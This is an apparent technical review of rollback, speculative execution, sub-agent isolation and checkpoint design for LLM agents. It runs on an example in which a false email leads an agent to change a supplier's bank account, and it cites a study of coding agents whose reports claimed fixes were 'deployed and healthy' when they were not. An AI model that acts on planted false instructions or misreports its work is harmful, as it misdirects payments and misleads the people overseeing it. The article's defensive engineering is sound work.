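A developer can avoid much of the work of removing false information from an agent's memory by running a trial in a separate context and discarding that context if the trial fails. The main agent's history and memory then stay as they were when the trial began, so the rollback is complete without any cleanup, provided that nothing from the trial reaches the main agent by another route.

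Much of the recent work on this design aims to save time. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 212 recorded sessions of coding agents on very long tasks. The average session spent 9,315 seconds waiting for tools, and running calls from the same step in parallel saved only 54 seconds. A runtime can use the wait to predict the agent's next steps and start them early. Many predictions are wrong, so the runtime has to keep their results away from the agent.

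### TomasuLLM step by step

TomasuLLM borrows its method from processors, which execute instructions early but make the results final in program order. It sits between the harness and the tools and works in five steps:

1. While a tool call is running, a small language model drafts the agent's next call. A second model predicts what that call will return, so the first can draft the call after it without waiting.
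2. Each drafted call runs in a copy-on-write sandbox, which shares the project's files until the call changes one and then gives the call its own copy.
3. The runtime records which files the call read or changed, and which files it looked for and did not find.
4. When the main agent requests its next call, the runtime checks whether it can use a drafted one.
5. If the checks succeed, the main agent receives the recorded result and the file changes become real. Otherwise the runtime discards the sandbox, which is called squashing, and runs the requested call normally.

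The condition for using a drafted call is

V(reuse) = V(act) ∧ V(dep) ∧ V(record) ∧ V(effect).

The first check requires that the main agent requested exactly the drafted call. The second requires that nothing the call depended on has changed. The third tests the recorded output, and the fourth tests whether the runtime can still apply the file changes.

In one recorded session, TomasuLLM ran a syntax check on a program file early. The main agent then edited the file before requesting the check. The second condition failed, so TomasuLLM discarded the result and repeated the check on the new version.

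After a miss, the runtime discards different work depending on the error. If the main agent requests a different call, the runtime drops the drafted call, its result and all later drafts built on it. If the call was right but its predicted output was wrong, the main agent still gets the real output, and the runtime drops only the later drafts that relied on the prediction. In both cases, the discarded reasoning belongs to the drafting models.

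Yu, Huang and colleagues also allow the runtime to keep text that the main model wrote ahead of time, if the calls and results behind it pass the checks. They credit "retained downstream reasoning" with saving a tenth of the original running time. It is unclear how this fits with their report that the main model did the same amount of work with and without TomasuLLM.

### AOSpec and reasoning from a guess

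In AOSpec, the main model itself reasons from guesses. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AOSPEC*, have a small model draft up to five possible outputs while a tool is still running. For each draft, the main model can start a provisional continuation, as if the tool had already returned that output. Most tool time comes from a few slow calls, so AOSpec ranks a possible output c by

V(c) = p(c) · T(c),

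where p(c) is its estimated probability and T(c) the estimated running time of a call with such an output.

Suppose an agent runs a test suite that takes a minute, and one draft predicts that all tests pass. The main model starts to prepare a release based on that prediction. If a test fails, AOSpec discards the release plan and everything that followed from it. If no draft matches the real output, the main model starts again from the verified history and the real output. The discarded text includes the main model's own conclusions, so the KV cache for that text must also be discarded, as the tests by Zhang and Yang showed.

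AOSpec keeps a continuation only if the draft matches the real output byte for byte. This discards some good reasoning, for example when only a process number differs. Chen, Guo and colleagues suggest ignoring such fields, but the continuation's context would then contain the invented process number, and the agent might later use it in a command to stop the process. The runtime could prevent this by inserting the real number and recomputing the text after it, but that would give up much of the time saved.

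AOSpec also runs predicted calls early in isolated copies of the environment. It uses the result only if the main model requests the same call and the copy started from the current version of the files. This rule is stricter than TomasuLLM's, which accepts a result even if unrelated files have changed.

### B-PASTE and the state of a whole branch

Song (2026), in *B-PASTE*, predicts short branches of future work from patterns in earlier sessions. Each branch has its own state,

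Sᵢ = (Mᵢ, Fᵢ, Eᵢ, Hᵢ),

which consists of its memory and context, its files, its execution environment and its history. A discarded branch would therefore take its notes and conclusions with it, as well as its file changes. Of the three designs, this one includes the most of the agent's reasoning state.

But if the main agent's request matches only the beginning of a branch, B-PASTE's runtime can reuse the partial state and continue from there. Song does not specify which of the four parts the main agent then inherits. If the branch had already drawn conclusions from a search result, reusing its context could pass on those conclusions along with the result. To prevent this, a developer would have to copy only the tool output and let the main agent interpret it.

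### Speed and correctness

| System | Speed compared with waiting for each tool | Test | Evidence of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TomasuLLM | 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three benchmarks | Live sessions | No wrongly accepted result in 4,010 audited checks |
| AOSpec | 11.8% to 32.5% less time, with larger savings for models that write faster | Replays of recorded sessions | Exact matching, with no measure of task success |
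| B-PASTE | 1.40 times as fast | One preliminary internal test | None reported |

TomasuLLM has the strongest evidence. The agent solved 41.7% of 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified both with and without it. The team also added 20 hidden dependencies to the tools, such as a file that changed after a call had read it, and TomasuLLM caught or avoided all of them.

The audit covered one call in ten. Yu, Huang and colleagues calculate with 95% confidence that the rate of wrongly accepted results is below 0.075%, or about one in 1,300. The longest session had 7,677 tool calls, so a session of that length could still contain a few errors. A wrongly accepted result would enter the main agent's context as an ordinary tool output, with nothing to mark it as speculative.

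AOSpec's replays follow a recorded sequence of actions, so they cannot show whether a live agent completes as many tasks. The exact match is a good reason to expect the same results, at least for calls that depend only on files. The gains from all three systems also depend on the task. TomasuLLM made one task 2.07 times as fast. It made two others only 1.03 times as fast, because the agent spent little time waiting for tools in them.

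### What a sub-agent reports

Developers more often isolate work by handing it to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares sub-agents to browser tabs, where the user can follow a tangent without losing the main thread. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent's tool calls and their results stay in its own conversation, and the parent agent receives only its final message. *CORPGEN* (2026), which simulates office work, uses sub-agents to stop one task from contaminating another. Its research agent browses the web and returns a structured report.

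A sub-agent's report still enters the main agent's context. In the Marlow example, a sub-agent could read the false email and return the message "Marlow's current account ends in 9026." The main agent would then have the account number without the email, as with the nightly supplier overview. If the supervisor aborts the sub-agent's run, deleting the sub-agent's context does not remove the message from the main agent's transcript. To prevent this, the harness would have to hold the message back until the supervisor approves the run.

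Reports can also be wrong when the work behind them is real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a fix as "deployed and healthy". A health check had succeeded, but it had run on the version deployed before the fix. A later agent that knows only the report cannot detect such an error. The developer also has little control over what the report includes. *Context Cartography* (2026) found that the sub-agent system it examined had no setting to control how much a sub-agent filters or compresses its findings.

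These works examine reports from ordinary tasks, so we can only infer that the same errors can survive an aborted branch. The inference is fairly safe because the parent's context holds the report in both cases.

### The choice between branches

Some agents try several approaches in parallel and keep one. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built a file system for this purpose. It gives each branch a separate view of the files in less than 350 microseconds and invalidates the other branches when one commits. Their accompanying library can select the first branch to succeed, the branch with the highest score, or the branch a judge prefers in pairwise comparisons.

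Choosing a winning branch can pass on information from a losing one, even if the software deletes all of the losing branch's files and text. Wang and Zheng do not discuss this, but it follows from how the selection rules work. If the first branch to succeed wins, a losing branch affects the outcome mainly through its speed. If the software scores each branch separately, a losing branch affects the outcome only through its score. If a judge reads several branches together, anything written in them can influence its decision.

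Suppose one branch prepares a payment to Marlow's account ending in 4471, a second prepares a request for new bank details, and a third reads the false email and reports that the old account is closed. A language model that judges all three reports may choose the request over the payment because of the third report. The main agent then receives only the request, with no record of the email that determined the choice.

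A choice between N branches can carry at most log₂ N bits: one bit for two branches, three for eight. A few bits are far too little to transmit an email, but one bit is enough to decide whether a payment goes out. A developer can reduce the risk by scoring branches with fixed tests and not showing the judge any text from the other branches.

TomasuLLM and AOSpec largely avoid this problem because the main agent's request or the tool's real output determines which speculative work is kept. The discarded branches don't influence that choice.

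### Shared memory and outside services

Separate contexts don't help if the branches share a memory. In *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, sub-agents can communicate by writing to a memory that their parent and siblings also read. If the parent later rejects a sub-agent's work, its notes would presumably remain readable unless the harness quarantines them until the work is committed. B-PASTE's definition of a branch includes memory, but Song reports no test of that part.

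A discarded branch can also leave traces with outside services. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same team as Atomix, gives the example of a user who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. To save time, the agent also searches in advance for available apartments and personal loans. It uses neither result, but the services have already logged the searches and could infer that the user may be short of money.

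The team compares the calls that a service observed with those it would have observed if the agent had made only the calls it ended up using. For a service i, the additional exposure is

Δᵢ = Oᵢ(S) \ Oᵢ(C),

where S is the set of all issued calls, C is the set of calls the agent used, and Oᵢ is what the service can see of them. No later rollback can make Δᵢ smaller, because the service already has the information.

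In a test with 30 tasks and fixed plans, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to identify each task's sensitive topic from what the services had received. It succeeded in 44% of cases without speculation and 97% with it. Limiting speculation to read-only tools left the success rate at 97%. Replacing sensitive search terms with generic ones reduced it to 53%, and using a local substitute for the outside service reduced it to 42%. When a language model planned the calls, the rate was 49% with unrestricted speculation, 4% with generic terms and 0% with local substitutes.

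The result contradicts the common assumption, shared by *SPECMEM* (2026) and Fareed, that a wrong guess about a read-only call only wastes work. *SPORK* (2026), which predicts the next call with a copy of the running model, also limits speculation to read-only tools, including web tools. B-PASTE allows early searches and downloads, although Song states that no speculative side effect is visible outside before the main agent confirms it. TomasuLLM's prototype avoids this exposure because it never calls remote services early.

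The exposure is mainly a privacy problem, but it could also affect the agent. Mohammadi and colleagues note that speculative calls change a service's caches and its records of how many requests a customer has made. Although they did not test this, a discarded branch might therefore use up the customer's quota, and the main agent would then get an error that nothing in its transcript explains.

### What isolation costs

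Speculation repeats and wastes work. The main agent in TomasuLLM accepted only 42% of the drafted calls that ran. The drafting models used 1,480 seconds of GPU time per task, compared with 1,640 for the main agent without speculation, and processor time in the sandboxes rose by 56%. Yu, Huang and colleagues estimate that the extra GPU capacity could instead serve about one more user.

AOSpec may cost more per wrong guess because the main model writes some of the discarded text. In one configuration, five drafts included the exact output only about a third of the time. Chen, Guo and colleagues measure the time saved but not the price of the discarded continuations, which a customer of a commercial model would probably pay for. Sub-agents also use extra tokens, and Anthropic counts their requests toward the same usage limits as the main conversation.

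An isolated branch can also lack information it needs. A new Claude sub-agent receives no earlier messages unless it is a copy of the current conversation, so Anthropic tells developers to put file paths, error messages and decisions into its instructions. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a main agent that failed to pass on the name of a data field. The sub-agent wrote code that looked for the data under three other names, and the finished program never received the contract it was supposed to review.

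The design also requires someone to recognise a trial before it starts. In the original Marlow run, the main agent read the email during ordinary work, which became an abandoned branch only after the later abort. The firm could run every change of bank details in a sub-agent until a supervisor approves it, but doing the same for all work would make the agent slow and forgetful.

Discarding a branch also discards anything useful the agent learned in it. This matters little when the branch was only a guess made to save time, since an agent that didn't speculate would not have learned those things either. It matters more when a sub-agent seriously tried to solve the problem, because a main agent that receives no report may repeat the failed attempt. Wang and Zheng include an option to pass feedback from a failed branch to the next attempt, which preserves useful findings but can also pass on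 false conclusions.

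## Resetting the context, and what a reset forgets

If the agent has already run the abandoned branch in its main context, it is too late to isolate the branch, but the harness can still rebuild the context without it. This context reset removes the branch's false claims and planted instructions. It can also remove the agent's only record of actions in the branch that nobody has undone, such as a payment.

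### Three forms of reset

The simplest reset is a new session with an empty transcript. The agent loses the whole conversation, including the useful part before the branch, but can still load its persistent memory.

A rewind is more selective. According to Claude Code Docs' *Checkpointing*, Anthropic's coding agent saves a checkpoint before each user prompt that starts a turn. The user can later pick one of these prompts and restore the conversation, the code, or both. The menu lists only prompts, so the user can't use it to return to a point partway through a turn.

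The third form replaces part of the conversation with a summary. In Claude Code, the user can summarise everything before or after a chosen prompt and specify what the summary should focus on. This is a weak way to remove the effects of an abandoned branch, because the summary may repeat a false claim, and the original messages stay in the session transcript, where Claude can still look up the details.

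After a rewind, Claude Code saves the shortened conversation only when the user sends the next prompt. If the user rewinds both code and conversation and then exits before sending another prompt, the cancelled messages can be back in the conversation later, while the files stay as the rewind left them.

A rewind can also leave changes in files after the record of them is gone from the agent's context. Claude Code restores files that the agent changed with its file editing tools, but not files that only a shell command changed. It also leaves in place most edits by sub-agents to files that the main agent had not touched, and normally any edits the user made in another program. Suppose a cancelled branch ran a script that converted all prices in a data file from dollars to euros. After a full rewind, the prices may still be in euros, but the agent no longer has any record of the conversion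 and may run it again.

### Four combinations of world and context

In the Marlow example, rollback software may or may not restore the supplier record, and the harness may or may not remove the run from the context, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Context still contains the run | Context is back to before the run |
|---|---|---|
| **Record restored to 4471** | The agent has read that 4471 is out of date. It may change the record again or pay 9026. | Record and context match. The agent pays 4471. |
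| **Record still lists 9026** | Record and context match, but the record is wrong. The agent can trace the change to the email. | The agent finds 9026 in the record and has no sign that anyone changed it. It pays 9026. |

Restoring only the record causes the contamination that the quarantines and cache repairs are meant to prevent. If the firm restores nothing, the false account remains in use, but the agent has an accurate history. It can correctly tell a supervisor why the record lists 9026, and it can change the record back.

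In this case, resetting only the context is worse than doing nothing. The account number then looks like ordinary company data, because the context no longer contains the email that would have explained the change or any sign that nobody phoned Marlow.

A run can also fall into several cells at once, because software can undo only some of the run's effects. Suppose the agent had paid Marlow's invoice 318, for $8,000, to the correct account before it read the email. The supervisor then aborts the run because of the changed bank details. The software restores the firm's database and the harness resets the context, but the bank has already sent the money.

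When a user next asks the agent to pay all open invoices, it will probably pay invoice 318 again. Checking the database first would not help, because the run marked the invoice as paid and the rollback changed it back to unpaid. Restoring the firm's systems more thoroughly removes more of the evidence that the payment was made.

### Why the bank does not recognise the repeat

Payment services have a standard protection against accidental repeats. The caller attaches a unique reference, called an idempotency key, to each request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the first result instead of paying again. An ordinary program can save the key and resend an identical request.

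*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that after a restore, the model writes the request again instead of resending the original. It generates a new reference, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. Even if the model is set to always pick its most probable token, small rounding differences on the graphics processors can change the output.

The team tested this with Claude Code running on the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank that detects duplicate payments by their reference. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without a restore. Each checkpoint was just before the payment, so the trials show what happens once an agent has lost its record of a payment, not how often agents lose one. A more capable model might well do the same, since nothing in its context would suggest that it had already paid.

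A reset can also bring back an approval that the agent has already used. If the checkpoint contains a single-use approval token, the agent has it again after the restore. In two trials, a service that checked only whether the token was genuine accepted it a second time. A service that kept its own list of used tokens rejected every attempt.

Zheng and colleagues collected user reports from 12 agent frameworks of problems such as duplicate emails and charges. They found no framework that ensures each tool action takes effect exactly once. Some of the reports involve retries or parallel agents, so they don't show how common repeated actions are after a rollback.

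ACRFence proposes a remedy of the same name, which sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If only details such as the reference or the time differ, ACRFence returns the old result without repeating the action. If the recipient or another important detail differs, it blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. It also warns the agent before the agent reuses an approval that has been used up.

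The team has not yet implemented ACRFence and acknowledges that the comparing model could make mistakes. Regular bills could be particularly difficult for it to judge. If Marlow charges $8,000 every month, the model might classify April's payment as a repeat of March's, and ACRFence would then return the old receipt. The agent would report an April payment that was never made.

### Five ways a restored state can fail

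Double payment is one of five failures that Wu and colleagues derive from their model of rollback, in which the restored system combines states from different moments. For the outside world, they define a test Γ(s, W), which equals 1 if the judgments and assumptions in a saved state s hold in the world W, and 0 otherwise. Let W_c be the world when the system saved the checkpoint and W_r the world when it restores it. A correct restore can still fail because

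Γ(s, W_c) = 1 but Γ(s, W_r) = 0.

In one demonstration, the coding agent Cline returned to a point where it was about to set up mail forwarding for a test mailbox. The mail service had meanwhile switched to the user's real mailbox, and the rollback did not switch it back. The agent repeated the step, and the service forwarded the user's real mail.

To find out how common the failures are, the team recorded 347 tasks from two benchmarks on each of five systems: LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4. In each of the 1,735 runs, the team restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the relevant later steps.

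| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits something the task needs | The agent's record says a configuration file is valid, but the file has reverted to its original template | 67.2% |
| The checkpoint combines parts from different moments | The conversation says the tests passed, but the files date from before the fix | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A saved list of recipients includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
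| The repeated steps turn out differently | A second random selection of tests misses a defect that the first one found | 67.7% |
| The agent loses its record of an outside effect | A payment went out, but the restored state lists it as pending | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues call the cases behind the high figures security failures, but they count any state as relevant to security if changing it could make the task fail or alter its outcome. Many of these cases may therefore be ordinary reliability problems. The low figure for lost effects is not reassuring, because most of the tasks took place in local files, databases or simulated environments. An agent that regularly handles invoices would have many more chances to forget a payment.

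E2B, which saves a sandbox's files and memory together, had neither of the first two failures, but its repeated steps still turned out differently in about half of the runs.

Saving a checkpoint before an action instead of after it only exchanges one error for another, such as a double payment for a missed one. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows with payments, messages and changes to online resources, and interrupted each workflow between the action and the checkpoint. When the action came first, recovery failed in 90 workflows, typically because the agent would repeat something it had already done. When the checkpoint came first, recovery failed in 93, because the agent would skip something it had never done. The interruption always came at the worst moment, so the failure rates are not estimates of everyday risk.

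Wu and colleagues therefore recommend transactions, idempotency keys or lasting records of outside effects. They also advise developers to save specific values instead of expressions whose meaning depends on the situation. They found 1,357 such expressions in the agents' saved states, most often "now" and "current state". The note "pay the current account" can refer to a different account after a restore, so it is safer to save "pay the account ending in 4471".

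### Approvals with a limited number of uses

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a lasting record of this kind. Across the paper's 10,152 runs with three families of models, agents that were unsure whether an action had worked made an equivalent second request in 39.8% of cases. The rate was 58.0% when the confirmation got lost and 24.0% after a delegation or restart. A system that only checks whether a token is new would approve all these requests, because each one gets a fresh token.

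Their system, CapLease, instead counts how often the agent has used each human approval. It keeps the count in a ledger, a database that no rollback may touch. For invoice 318, it would work like this:

1. The supervisor approves the payment. The ledger stores the action in a standard form, the identifier of this approval and the number of permitted uses, here one.
2. When the agent requests the payment, the ledger marks that use as prepared and computes an idempotency key from the stored record.
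3. The software sends the payment to the bank with this key.
4. The bank returns a receipt with the same key, and the ledger marks the use as committed.

If the system crashes between the last two steps, it finds the prepared entry and sends the request again with the same key. The bank recognises the key and returns the earlier result. This closes the gap in Wu and colleagues' test, because the ledger entry predates the action and the key makes the request safe to repeat. If the payment is already committed, the ledger rejects a new request under the same approval, however the model words it.

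For an approval with b permitted uses, Xu and colleagues show that

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b,

where N_issue is the number of uses the ledger makes available, N_admit the number it allows to proceed, and N_effect the number of actions that really happen. The first inequality holds only if the bank honours the key. When the team used a service that ignored it, duplicates occurred. With a service that honoured it, they found none in 12,000 tests that killed and restarted the process at different points.

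Two differently worded requests for the same action must have the same standard form. In a test on 324 equivalent pairs, rules written for each tool reduced the share of missed matches from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules produced no false matches in another 324 pairs of different actions. This approach also handles Marlow's monthly bills better than comparison by a language model, since each month's payment has its own approval.

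But the ledger does not prevent a second payment if the rollback returns the agent to a point before the approval. The agent would then ask the supervisor to approve invoice 318 again. If the supervisor agreed, the ledger would treat this as a new approval and allow the payment. To prevent that, the approval screen would have to show earlier payments for the same invoice.

The protection comes from the lasting record, not from any particular kind of token. Xu and colleagues also built a version that keeps all the information on a central server, and it prevented duplicates just as well.

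### Restoring the whole sandbox

Much of a coding agent's relevant state is in its sandbox, including installed packages and running programs. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, interrupted tasks on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and compared methods of recovery. Restoring only the conversation recovered 8% to 13% of tasks correctly, and restoring the conversation and files recovered 28% to 42%. Their system, Crab, which also restores running programs, recovered every task correctly.

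The failures resemble the top left cell of the Marlow table. The conversation describes packages and programs that no longer exist, and the agent relies on them. A capable model can detect this and repair some of the damage. In a preliminary test with 50 tasks, a model that had only its conversation completed 28%, while a replay of its original commands completed 6%. But when the files were also restored, the model completed 34% and the replay 48%. Wu, Chang and colleagues suggest that some of the model's attempted repairs disrupted the task further.

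Saving the whole sandbox after every step made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long with 96 sandboxes on one machine. Crab instead observes what each step changes in the operating system and saves only what is needed, usually while the agent is waiting for the model. More than 75% of steps changed nothing that a recovery would need. Even with one crash per task, the total time stayed within 1.9% of a run without faults.

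In another experiment, the team let agents request a rollback instead of cleaning up with shell commands, which reduced running time by up to 29%.

According to *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), Crab also supplies saved responses so that a restored agent does not repeat completed actions. But Crab restores only the sandbox. If the agent paid an invoice from inside it, the bank's records still show the payment after the restore.

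### One restore point and a log that stays

A developer can combine these methods. In the Marlow example, the harness would save the database, transcript and memory together when the run begins, along with a copy of the cache or the means to rebuild it. During the run, it would record every outside effect in an append-only log. If the supervisor aborts the run, the harness would compensate for the effects it can, log the compensation, restore every store to that starting point, and tell the agent which effects remain.

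Guo and colleagues' Planarian already does part of this. Each of its restore points covers files, running programs and changes to remote services as a single version. Planarian stores its description of that version, and of any failed attempts that started from it, separately from the version, so a rollback does not erase the description. In tests on system and database administration, this added 1% to 3% to completion time.

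The harness also needs a way to check that every store is at the same point. Shah and Kathrotia propose a rollback record that lists the identifiers of the environment, transcript and memory snapshots, the identifiers of the server's cache and session, and the effects that have already taken place. Suppose the database, transcript and memory have returned to restore point 12, but the cache belongs to a session that continued beyond it. The harness can detect the mismatch by comparing identifiers, then repair the cache before the agent continues. If a commercial provider does not disclose its cache identifiers, the harness notes this in the record and, after a rollback, resends the prompt in a way that bypasses the old cache.

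Each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so an auditor can tell if someone later changes or deletes an entry. Writing a rollback record took a median of about 15 microseconds.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their complete set of records, which also covers events such as memory writes and delegation, on 240 multi-step runs. Half of the runs were harmless. Shah and Kathrotia inserted faults into the other half, with 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault. Only two kinds concerned rollback: an approval that the agent reused after the rollback, and a cache that the server had not reset.

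| Records | Faults detected | False alarms in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Log of tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Common tracing format for AI applications | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Shah and Kathrotia's full records | 98.3% | 0% |

The tool log missed both kinds of rollback fault, plausibly because a tool call looks the same whether or not the cache behind it is out of date. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the approval and cache identifiers from their own records, the share of faulty runs they could trace to the exact step that caused the fault fell from 98.3% to 65.0%. That is a drop of 40 runs, the same number as in the two rollback groups combined, but the paper does not say which runs they were.

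The 98.3% score probably overstates how well the records would work in practice, because Shah and Kathrotia designed them with these kinds of fault in mind and haven't yet tested them on live agents in production. A fault that the records detect also still has to be repaired.

The log of outside effects changes what counts as a complete rollback. Under the original criterion, the agent's next decision should be the same as if the branch had never run. But an agent that never ran the branch would pay invoice 318. A better comparison is with an agent that never ran the branch but knows which of its effects remain:

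π(· | g, h′, M′, x) = π(· | g, hᵣ + E, Mᵣ, x) for every x,

where E is the list of remaining effects, which the harness adds to the restored history hᵣ. For invoice 318, E would contain the amount, the date, the recipient and the bank's reference.

The harness should take these details from its log and not ask the model to summarise the cancelled run, since a summary could bring back the run's mistaken conclusions. Even an accurate entry can be risky. If the agent had paid the invoice to the account ending in 9026, the entry would have to include that number so the firm could try to recover the money. That would put the number back in the agent's context, so the harness should also record in the entry that nobody had verified the account and that the supervisor had cancelled the run.

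## Keeping the lessons of a failed attempt without its stale claims

A restored agent can learn from a list of remaining effects what it has already done, but not why its last attempt failed. To keep the agent from repeating the mistake, the harness has to preserve what the agent learned without bringing back claims that the rollback made false.

### Erasing and learning

The case for erasing everything is that nobody has to decide which of the agent's conclusions were sound. A complete rollback also removes mistakes that nobody has noticed. And a fresh attempt can succeed by chance. If an attempt from the checkpoint fails with probability p, and the world is the same each time, then n independent attempts all fail with probability

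pⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, four attempts all fail only about 6% of the time. A user who cancelled a task because they no longer want it doesn't need a second attempt.

Keeping lessons matters because a complete rollback returns the agent to the exact state in which it made its mistake. The chance p that an attempt fails therefore stays the same, and only new information can lower it. An agent that misunderstands what a command does will probably misunderstand it again. By the same formula, if p = 0.95, four attempts all fail about 81% of the time.

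*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm done by each extreme. Its system, of the same name, lets a coding agent return to an earlier checkpoint. The system restores the files and the context, then adds the agent's note about the failed attempt. The team removed one part of the system at a time and tested each version with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks.

| What happens when the agent gives up on an attempt | Tasks completed |
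|---|---|
| Files and context go back, and the note carries over | 87.8% |
| Files and context go back, without a note | 51.2% |
| Files go back, but the old context stays | 65.9% |
| Context goes back, but the changed files stay | 43.9% |
| No rollback, so the agent continues from where it is | 62.2% |

Performance fell by 22 percentage points when the failed attempt stayed in the context, and by 37 when the note was missing. Without the note, the agent did worse than one that never rolled back. One likely reason is that the model always picked its most probable next token, which makes repeated mistakes more likely. The test also ended a run after five consecutive rejections for the same reason, so an agent that kept repeating an error had few chances to correct it.

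### How Rollback-Induced Reflection works

In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu and colleagues propose Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), a method meant to separate a failed attempt's lessons from its stale claims. It requires deciding when to roll back, how far, and what to keep.

RIR saves a checkpoint before every action. The agent has a rollback tool, but the tool only submits a request with a reason. A separate call to the same language model, the reviewer, then approves or rejects the request. The reviewer also inspects the run on a schedule, because an agent that is going in circles may not notice. If it lets the run continue, it rates the urgency of the next review as a number ρ between 0 and 1, and that review takes place after

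L = L_min + (1 − ρ)(L_max − L_min)

steps. With the default limits of 4 and 8, the most urgent rating leads to a review after four steps and the least urgent after eight.

The reviewer's instructions are to look first for a simple obstacle that the agent can fix without a rollback. For example, an action may have had no effect because the agent was in the wrong room. The reviewer should approve a rollback if the attempt has stopped producing new information or if an earlier choice now blocks the goal.

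To choose a checkpoint, the model first narrows the run down to a range that probably contains the decisive mistake. It then compares short descriptions of the saved states in that range and should select

r* = max{i : l ≤ i ≤ u and Escape(i) = 1}.

Here l and u are the ends of the range, and Escape(i) equals 1 if restoring checkpoint i removes the obstacle. The rule picks the latest such checkpoint, so the agent loses as little good work as possible.

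Before the restoration, another call to the model reads the steps that RIR is about to discard and updates the memory. The whole rollback is then

(sₜ, hₜ, M) → (sᵣ, hᵣ, M⁺).

The world s and the history h return to step r, while the memory changes from M to an edited version, M⁺. The harness replaces M with M⁺ in the agent's instructions. The memory has four fields.

| Field | Contents | Change at a rollback |
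|---|---|---|
| Task objective | The goal | None |
| Environment model | Observed facts, options that the evidence rules out, and what actions and tools require | The reviewer's new findings join the old ones |
| Attempt history | Milestones that earlier attempts reached, and how they reached them | Milestones from the abandoned attempt join the old ones |
| Failure analysis | Why the latest attempt failed, and under which conditions | A new analysis replaces the old one |

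None of the fields describes the agent's current state, such as where it is or what it has finished. The restored history already contains this information as of step r. The model that writes the memory has just read a branch that ended at step t, so its description of the present would be out of date after the rollback. Milestones therefore have to be written as past events, such as "an earlier attempt installed the package", which remains true after the rollback even if the package is no longer installed.

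Ordinary summaries include current progress and clear next steps, as in Codex's compaction instruction, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces. This makes sense when the agent continues from where it stopped. After a rollback, the progress may no longer exist and the next steps may depend on it, so RIR's instructions forbid both.

The instructions also limit what counts as a lesson. A fact must come from an action and its result, not from a plan or guess in the agent's reasoning. The explanation of a failure must include the conditions under which it happened, because otherwise the agent might avoid a useful action altogether in the next attempt. The instructions also forbid sweeping conclusions such as "the target does not exist", since a failed search covers only the places the agent checked.

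### One failed attempt, sorted

Yu and colleagues publish the log of a run in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent had to put a soap bottle in the toilet. It opened three cabinets without finding one, took a spray bottle from the third, and put that on the toilet. It noticed the mistake and requested a rollback. The reviewer agreed, and RIR returned to checkpoint 5, just before the agent opened cabinet 3.

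Under RIR's rules, the information from this attempt sorts roughly as follows.

| Statement | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent is at the toilet." | Discard | The rollback moved it back to cabinet 3 |
| "The spray bottle is on the toilet." | Discard | The rollback reversed this |
| "Cabinets 1 and 2 contain candles and a cloth." | Keep | The attempt changed nothing in them |
| "A soap bar and toilet paper are on the toilet." | Keep | They were there before the agent put anything down |
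| "The attempt failed because the agent took a spray bottle instead of a soap bottle." | Keep | This explains a past event |
| "Cabinet 3 contains a spray bottle." | Verify again | The agent removed it, and the statement is true only if the rollback put it back |
| "There is no soap bottle in the cabinets." | Verify again | The agent opened only three, and there may be others |

In the second attempt, the agent opened cabinet 3 again, went to a countertop it hadn't visited, found the soap bottle and completed the task.

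This run is better evidence for restoring the world than for keeping the lessons. Yu and colleagues say the memory preserved what the agent had learned from its search, but the agent had opened cabinets 1 and 2 before checkpoint 5, so the restored history also included their contents. The agent needed the memory only for what it learned after that checkpoint, and it looked into cabinet 3 again anyway.

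The choice of checkpoint wasn't ideal either. Checkpoint 6, after the agent had opened cabinet 3 but before it took the spray bottle, would also have avoided the mistake and saved a step.

### Results and ablations

Yu and colleagues tested RIR on ALFWorld, on ScienceWorld's simulated science experiments, and on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, code and files. The table gives the average success rate across the three. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and acting and has no recovery method. A Reflexion agent starts over after a failure, using a written reflection on what went wrong. GA-Rollback is an earlier rollback system.

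| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | GA-Rollback | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.20% | 43.91% | 40.99% | 47.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.86% | 58.06% | 47.72% | 69.43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.91% | 73.50% | 69.97% | 76.54% |

RIR beat the best alternative by 3.09, 6.57 and 3.04 percentage points. The 6.57-point gain, with DeepSeek-V3, is over an agent with no recovery method, because every other recovery method tested made that model worse. RIR came second in only one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, scoring 50.66% on GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion scored 52.63%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the 24-step limit left too little time to benefit from a rollback.

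The team also ran RIR on ScienceWorld without one of its two main parts.

| Model | No recovery | Lessons without rollback | Rollback without lessons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 31.37% | 33.95% | 35.42% | 36.67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.89% | 70.48% | 69.37% | 76.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.11% | 75.64% | 74.17% | 79.70% |

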